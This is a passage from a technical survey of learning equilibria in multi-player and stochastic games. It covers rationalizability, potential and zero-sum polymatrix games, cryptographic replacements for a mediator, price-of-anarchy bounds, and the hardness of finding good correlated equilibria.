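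An exact CE uses only rationalizable actions, but an approximate CE may use others. In a two-player game with rewards between 0 and 1 and Δ = 0.2, a player in an ε-approximate CE uses actions removed in the first round with probability at most 5ε. An action removed in the second round is guaranteed to be bad only while the opponent avoids the first-round actions, so the limit rises to 35ε, and for the third round to 215ε. Wang and colleagues cite games in which an approximate CE uses only actions that are eventually removed, unless ε is of order 2^(−N) or smaller.

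Identifying all rationalizable actions takes at least on the order of N^(M−1) samples, because showing that an action is dominated means checking it against the other players' joint actions. Finding a single rationalizable profile takes far fewer. The players start from any joint action, and in each round everyone switches to a best response to the previous profile. A best response to actions that survive k rounds of removing dominated actions survives k + 1 rounds, so if removal takes L rounds in total, L rounds of best responses are enough.

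Wang and colleagues use this profile as the starting point for learning algorithms based on Hedge. The table omits constants and logarithms. The example has ten players, ten actions, L = 5 and Δ = ε = 0.1.

| Goal | Samples | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One rationalizable profile | LMN/Δ² | 50,000 |
| Rationalizable CCE | LMN/Δ² + MN/ε² | 60,000 |
| Rationalizable CE | LMN/Δ² + MN²/min(ε², Δ²) | 150,000 |

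The requirement is therefore manageable, although L can be nearly as large as MN. These results are for one-shot games. In games with several steps, whether an action is dominated depends on which equilibrium the players use later, as with Wait at step 1 of Go-or-Wait.

### Games with a potential

A Markov potential game has a single function Φ that tracks every player's incentives. For every player i, all policies πᵢ and π′ᵢ, and all policies π₋ᵢ of the others,

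Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the value from the start of the game and each player uses a Markov policy. The simplest case is a cooperative game, in which all players receive the same reward and Φ is their common value. The potential removes the obstacle because a player who improves her own position also raises Φ. Improvements can't go round in circles, and they have to end at a Nash equilibrium.

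Song and colleagues turn this into a learning algorithm called Nash-CA (for "coordinate ascent"):

1. The players fix deterministic policies and play enough episodes to estimate what each of them earns.
2. One player at a time learns a near-best response while all the others keep their policies. A single-agent algorithm with exploration does this in about H³SN/ε² episodes.
3. If the largest estimated improvement exceeds ε/2, that player adopts her new policy and the process repeats. Otherwise it stops.

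The algorithm stops after at most 4Φ_max/ε repetitions, where Φ_max is the largest value of Φ and the smallest is zero. Φ_max is at most MH, so the total is of order

M² · H⁴ · S · N/ε³ episodes.

For ten players, five actions, ten states, five steps and ε = 0.5, this is 25 million episodes. V-learning's bound for a CCE is only 625,000, but the players here get a deterministic Nash equilibrium and need no shared random seed to play it, though they must take turns while learning. Earlier guarantees for policy-gradient methods grew as 1/ε⁶ and depended on how well the players' initial behaviour covered the states. Song and colleagues' lower bound for deterministic equilibria is H²MN/ε², or 5,000 episodes in this example, so there may be room for improvement.

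Cui and colleagues extend the method to games with linear features. In a congestion game with F roads, their bound is M²F²/ε³.

A stochastic game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game, as Go-or-Wait shows. Chicken has a potential of 1 for (Careful, Careful), 2 for each outcome with exactly one Dare, and 0 for (Dare, Dare). If both players wait and then play (Dare, Careful), they get 7 and 2. Player 1 then switches to Go and loses 3, and player 2 switches to Go and gains 1. Player 1 returns to her first policy and loses 1, and player 2 does the same and loses 2. In a Markov potential game, each player's gain or loss would equal the change in Φ, so these changes would add up to zero when both players are back at their first policies. Here they add up to −5. This happens because the players' early decisions affect access to X, which is worth different amounts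 to each of them.

### Zero-sum games between pairs

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players reach a Nash equilibrium if each independently plays their own marginal strategy from a CCE. With three players, the zero-sum condition alone does not make a Nash equilibrium easier to find, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two players' rewards.

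*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (Kalogiannis and Panageas, 2023) studies games in which players interact only in pairs and all rewards add up to zero. The construction above violates the pairwise condition because the third player's reward depends on the joint action of the other two.

In the one-shot case, pairwise rewards make it possible to turn any CCE into a Nash equilibrium. Let D be a CCE, and let x be the strategies in which each player randomises independently with the same probabilities as in D. If player i commits to a fixed action b, her expected reward depends on each opponent's probabilities separately, so it is the same against D as against x. Because D is a CCE, she earns at least rᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ) under D for every b, and so at least rᵢ(x). The players' rewards sum to zero under both D and x, so nobody can earn strictly more under D. Everyone therefore earns the same under both.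 This means no fixed action improves on x, so x is a Nash equilibrium. If D is only an ε-approximate CCE, a player can gain at most Mε by deviating from x.

Any algorithm that finds an approximate Markov CCE, such as PReBO, therefore yields an approximate Nash equilibrium in the games that Kalogiannis and Panageas consider. The CCE has to be Markov so that each player can work out her own probabilities at every state and step.

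When the game has several steps, the transitions must be restricted too. Farina and colleagues describe the result as one for games with a single controller. For every other player, the expected value of the future then acts as one more pairwise interaction with the controller, and the totals still add up to zero. The one-shot argument therefore works at each state, going backwards from the last step. If two players jointly determined the next state, a third player's future would depend on their joint action. What she earns could then change if the players randomised separately, even if all immediate rewards came from pairs.

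## What a correlated equilibrium is worth to the players

Outside the classes of games in which players can learn a Nash equilibrium, a correlated plan is usually the best they can hope to reach, and it may still give them low payoffs. Nash equilibrium was meant to describe stable behaviour among people who act without coordination. A correlated equilibrium is also stable, but only against players who leave the plan one at a time, and only once the players have received instructions.

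### Who supplies the correlation

In the textbook version, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each player only her own part. Learning algorithms such as PLL and V-learning use a common seed instead, which requires no trusted person. But everyone sees the seed, so each player can work out what the others will do. In the best CE of Chicken, both players are Careful half the time, and each Dares alone a quarter of the time. If a public seed selects (Careful, Careful), each player knows that the other will be Careful and prefers to Dare. With public signals alone, only lotteries over Nash equilibria are stable. In Chicken, these lotteries give a total payoff of at most 9.33, compared with 10.5 for the best CE.

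A learned plan can have the same weakness. In PLL, the seed picks a past occasion, and each player repeats what she did then. A player who remembers what the others did on that occasion knows what they are about to do. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover deviations that use this knowledge, because they depend on the seed and not just on her own recommended action.

Players could also try to replace the mediator by talking before they play. Bárány showed that four or more players can reach any CE this way, but that two players with unlimited computing power get nothing beyond lotteries over Nash equilibria. In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, found a way for two players who cannot break encryption. The players first agree on a list of joint actions. For the best CE of Chicken, the list contains (Careful, Careful) twice and each outcome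 with exactly one Dare once. Then they proceed as follows:

1. Player 1 shuffles the list, encrypts every action separately and sends the result to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks one encrypted pair at random. She re-encrypts player 1's action, so that player 1 can't tell where in the list it came from, and adds a random number to her own action without decrypting it. She sends both back.
3. Player 1 decrypts her own action. She also decrypts player 2's, but sees only a scrambled value, which she returns.
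4. Player 2 subtracts the random number and reads her action.

To prevent cheating, each player also proves that she followed the rules, without revealing anything else. An optimised version needs only five messages. In a game with several steps, the players would have to run the protocol at each state as they reach it, since an EFCE may no longer be an equilibrium if players see their recommendations early.

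A player who dislikes her recommendation may break off the protocol before the other player learns his. In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, he then holds her to the lowest payoff he can force on her. In Chicken he does this by Daring, which leaves the cheater with at most 2 and is also the best reply to Careful. In other games, punishing may hurt the punisher so much that nobody would believe the threat. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that a protocol can avoid such empty threats exactly when every recommendation pays a player at least as much as her worst Nash equilibrium. For any number of actions from four up, they construct a two-player game with a CE that both players prefer to every Nash equilibrium but that no protocol can implement without empty threats.

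### When somebody does not follow the plan

The equilibrium condition ensures that a player gains nothing by ignoring her recommendation, but it doesn't limit how much she harms the others by doing so. Suppose player 1 always Dares in X while player 2 obeys the best CE. Player 2 is Careful three quarters of the time, so player 1 earns 7 · 3/4 = 5.25, the same as she would earn by obeying. Player 2's payoff falls from 5.25 to 2 · 3/4 = 1.5.

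The CE that puts probability 1/3 on each outcome other than (Dare, Dare) is safer than the best CE. It gives each player 5, and a player who always Dares earns only 14/3, so she has a reason to obey. Each player gets a quarter of a point less than in the best CE. The best CE often lacks such a margin, because maximising the total payoff makes some incentive constraints bind.

Players can also follow different equilibria and end up, for example, both Daring. A shared mediator prevents this, but the players still have to agree on which mediator, seed or list to use. With Nash equilibria, they likewise have to agree on which one to play. A correlated plan moves this problem to an earlier stage, when agreeing may be easier.

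### How good the total payoff is

Correlation can make the players better off than any Nash equilibrium does, but it can also make them worse off. The table compares plans for Chicken in state X.

| Plan | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Worst CE | 3.6 each | 7.2 |
| Pure Nash equilibrium | 7 and 2 | 9 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4.67 each | 9.33 |
| Best CE | 5.25 each | 10.5 |
| Both Careful (not an equilibrium) | 6 each | 12 |

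In the worst CE, both players Dare a fifth of the time, and exactly one Dares the rest of the time. A player told to Dare thinks the other will be Careful with probability 2/3, which makes her indifferent between Daring and being Careful. A player told to be Careful knows the other will Dare.

The usual way to bound such losses is a smoothness argument, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, turned into a general theory. Let W(a) be the total payoff from the joint action a, and let a* be the joint action with the highest total. A one-shot game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every a,

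Σᵢ rᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(a*) − μ · W(a).

The left-hand side adds up what each player would earn if she alone switched to her part of a*. The theorem states that every CCE of such a game has an expected total of at least λ/(1 + μ) times W(a*). To prove it, let D be a CCE. Then

E[W(a)] = Σᵢ E[rᵢ(a)] ≥ Σᵢ E[rᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ λ · W(a*) − μ · E[W(a)].

The first inequality holds because no player gains by committing to a*ᵢ, and the second follows from smoothness. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 + μ gives the result.

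Chicken is smooth with λ = 1/3 and μ = −4/9. When both players are Careful, the left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is 12 and the right-hand side is 9.33. Both sides are 8 when exactly one player Dares, and 4 when both do. The bound is therefore λ/(1 + μ) = (1/3)/(5/9) = 3/5 of the total payoff of 12 when both are Careful, or 7.2, which is the total in the worst CE.

The theorem also covers play during learning. If every player's average regret is at most ε, the players' average total reward falls short of the bound by at most Mε/(1 + μ). This guarantee needs no seed, because it concerns the rewards they receive while learning.

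In some classes of games, the worst CCE is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. In congestion games whose costs rise linearly with the number of users, a smoothness argument shows that the total cost of any CCE is at most 2.5 times the minimum, and some pure Nash equilibria are that bad. When each player just chooses one of several parallel links, however, the total cost of a pure Nash equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, while that of a mixed equilibrium can be higher. *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012) describes games in which the smoothness bound holds for every CE but can fail for a CCE. In such games, players have a reason to aim for a CE, even though V-learning needs a factor of N more episodes to find one than to find a CCE.

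*On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) shows that certain no-regret algorithms approach a Nash equilibrium when a smoothness argument guarantees that every equilibrium is fully efficient.

### The bound in stochastic games

In a stochastic game, a player who switches to her part of a* also changes which state comes next. D'Andrea and Light handle this with an extra term in their 2026 paper. Let W(s, a) be the total immediate reward in state s, and let a* maximise it. Their condition, for every s, a and profile Π, is

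Σᵢ [ Qᵢ(s, (a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ); Π) − Qᵢ(s, a; Π) ] ≥ λ · W(s, a*) − (1 + μ) · W(s, a) − ξ,

where ξ ≥ 0 allows for the effect on future rewards. In a Markov Bayes CCE, the left-hand side is at most zero on average at every state that occurs. Rearranging gives

E[W(s, a)] ≥ ( λ · W(s, a*) − E[ξ] )/(1 + μ).

ξ is small in some games with many players. Suppose the one-shot game at every state is smooth and the next state depends on a weighted average of all players' actions. Then ξ is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the players' individual influences on the next-state probabilities. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 players who can each shift those probabilities by at most 0.001, ξ is at most 0.9, while the total reward per step can be as high as 100.

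This bound is weak because its benchmark is the best immediate total at the states the players actually visit. In Go-or-Wait, two players who both choose Go get the highest immediate total at each step, 2 and then 6. Their overall total is 8, but it would be 10.5 if they waited and then followed the best CE in X.

*Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) had already applied smoothness to the values of complete policies, so the benchmark is the best long-run total. The three-line proof then works for any NFCCE, but the guarantee can be loose. For Go-or-Wait it gives a total of at least 4.67, but each player can secure 4 by choosing Go, so every equilibrium totals at least 8. Stronger constants exist for special classes of games. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) shows that in certain covering games, Nash equilibria reach at least half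 of the best total, or about 63 per cent under another rule for dividing the rewards.

### Finding a good equilibrium

Learning leads to an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. D'Andrea and Light prove that every Markov Bayes CCE is the long-run result of some algorithms with low regret and accurate value estimates. These two properties therefore do not rule out any of these equilibria, though a particular algorithm may reach only some of them.

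For two players, a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium (CE) with the highest total payoff. With many players the program is too large to solve, so one has to work with games that have a short description. In most of the standard classes of such games, the ellipsoid method finds some CE in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008) that finding one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in many of these classes.

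| Type of game | Finding the equilibrium with the highest total |
|---|---|
| Full reward table | Polynomial in the size of the table |
| Anonymous games, where only the number of others choosing each action matters | Polynomial |
| Graphical games on tree-like networks | Polynomial |
| Polymatrix, congestion and general graphical games | NP-hard |

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, showed that even finding a CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard. They start from a game in which it is hard to tell whether any joint action reaches a total of K. They modify it so that the players share the total equally and each has an extra action, Quit. A player who Quits alone gets K/M and the others get nothing. If several Quit, each of them gets a much smaller amount and the rest get nothing. Everybody Quitting is then an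 equilibrium, and its total can be as low as K/M. In any better equilibrium, sometimes nobody Quits. Each player could then have had K/M by Quitting, so some joint action must reach a total of K. So if we could tell whether a better equilibrium exists, we could tell whether the original game can reach K.

The result extends to approximate equilibria and to potential games, so unless P = NP, no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a higher total reward than the worst equilibrium in all of these games. Smoothness bounds, which apply to every equilibrium, are therefore the main general guarantee left. One exception is aggregative games, where a player's reward depends on her own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total quantity produced in a market. For these games, Barman and Ligett compute an approximate CE with a nearly optimal total reward.

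Finding the best normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) of a game with several steps is NP-hard in general. *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games with two players and no chance moves.

### Selection rules in early experiments

In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald and Hall (2003) built the choice of equilibrium into the learning algorithm. At each state, the players compute a CE of the one-shot game given by their current value estimates. They can choose the CE that maximizes the total payoff, the worst-off player's payoff or the best-off player's payoff. Under a fourth rule, each player plays her part in the CE that is best for her. In Chicken, the first two rules give each player 5.25, the third gives one player 7 and the other 2, and the fourth makes both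 players Dare. All four versions converged in tests on small two-player grid games and a simplified soccer game.

Choosing the best correlated equilibrium at each state need not give the best plan for the whole game. Suppose two players each start with 2 and can Share or Take. Taking adds 1 to a player's own payoff and subtracts 2 from the other's. If both Share, they go to state K, and otherwise to L. Each of these states has two equilibria, one giving each player 3 and the other giving each player 1. If the players use the better equilibrium in both states, both Take at step 1 and end up with 1 + 3 = 4. If they use the worse one in L, a player whose opponent Shares gets 3 + 1 = 4 by Taking and 2 + 3 = 5 by Sharing, so both Share and end up with 5.

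The JPSRO algorithm, from *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021), keeps a pool of complete policies for each player. It repeatedly computes a CE or CCE of the game in which players choose from their pools, then adds each player's best response to her pool. Marris and colleagues propose choosing the equilibrium that spreads its probability most evenly, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. This equilibrium is unique and easy to compute, but not necessarily good for the players. In Chicken it gives a total payoff of 8.47, less than any Nash equilibrium gives.

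JPSRO converged in tests on three-player Kuhn poker, a trading game and a smuggling game called Sheriff. These tests, like those of correlated Q-learning, involved only two or three players, and both methods need tables that grow exponentially with the number of players. So the experiments show that correlated equilibria are usable targets in small games, but not how they would work in large groups.

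### Deviations by groups

A CCE only rules out gains for a player who deviates alone. In Chicken, both players would gain by moving together from the CE with the highest total payoff to (Careful, Careful), where each gets 6. If the two can also agree on a lottery, they can both gain from every CE except the pure Nash equilibria, where one player gets 7 and the other 2. So the CE with the highest total payoff is not the safest against joint deviations.

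With more players, a group can gain at the expense of the rest. Suppose three players each name another player. Two who name each other earn 3 each, and the third gets nothing. A mediator picks one of the three pairs at random, tells those two to name each other, and tosses a coin to decide which of them the third should name. Each player then expects 2. Nobody gains by deviating alone, because a player who always names the same partner succeeds half the time and earns 1.5 on average. But two players who agree beforehand to name each other earn 3 each. If players can make such deals only after hearing the recommendations, the plan is safe, because the two chosen players already earn the maximum.

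Aumann's strong equilibrium requires that no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. Many games have no such equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the only CCE is for both players to defect, and both gain if they cooperate instead. Checking the condition also takes much more computation as the number of players grows, since ten players can form 1,023 groups. No-regret learning doesn't help, because each player compares her payoff only with what she could have earned by changing her own behaviour.

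Binding deposits can make some joint deviations pointless. In Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (2026), two players each pay a deposit into a program on a blockchain, which publicly announces a joint action. After playing, each player tells the program whether to return or destroy the other's deposit. In Chicken, the program can always announce (Careful, Careful), with deposits of 2. A player who Dares gains 1 but loses her deposit, so both obey and the total payoff is 12, more than in any CE. They also have no reason to deviate together, since no other outcome is better for both.

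This scheme works only if each player can see what the other did. It also gives each player power over the other's money, which she could use for extortion. Hubáček and Yeo show that their protocol is safe from extortion if the announced action pays both players equally, but they assume that players are identifiable and can go to court. Because the deposits change the payoffs, the result is no longer an equilibrium of the original game.
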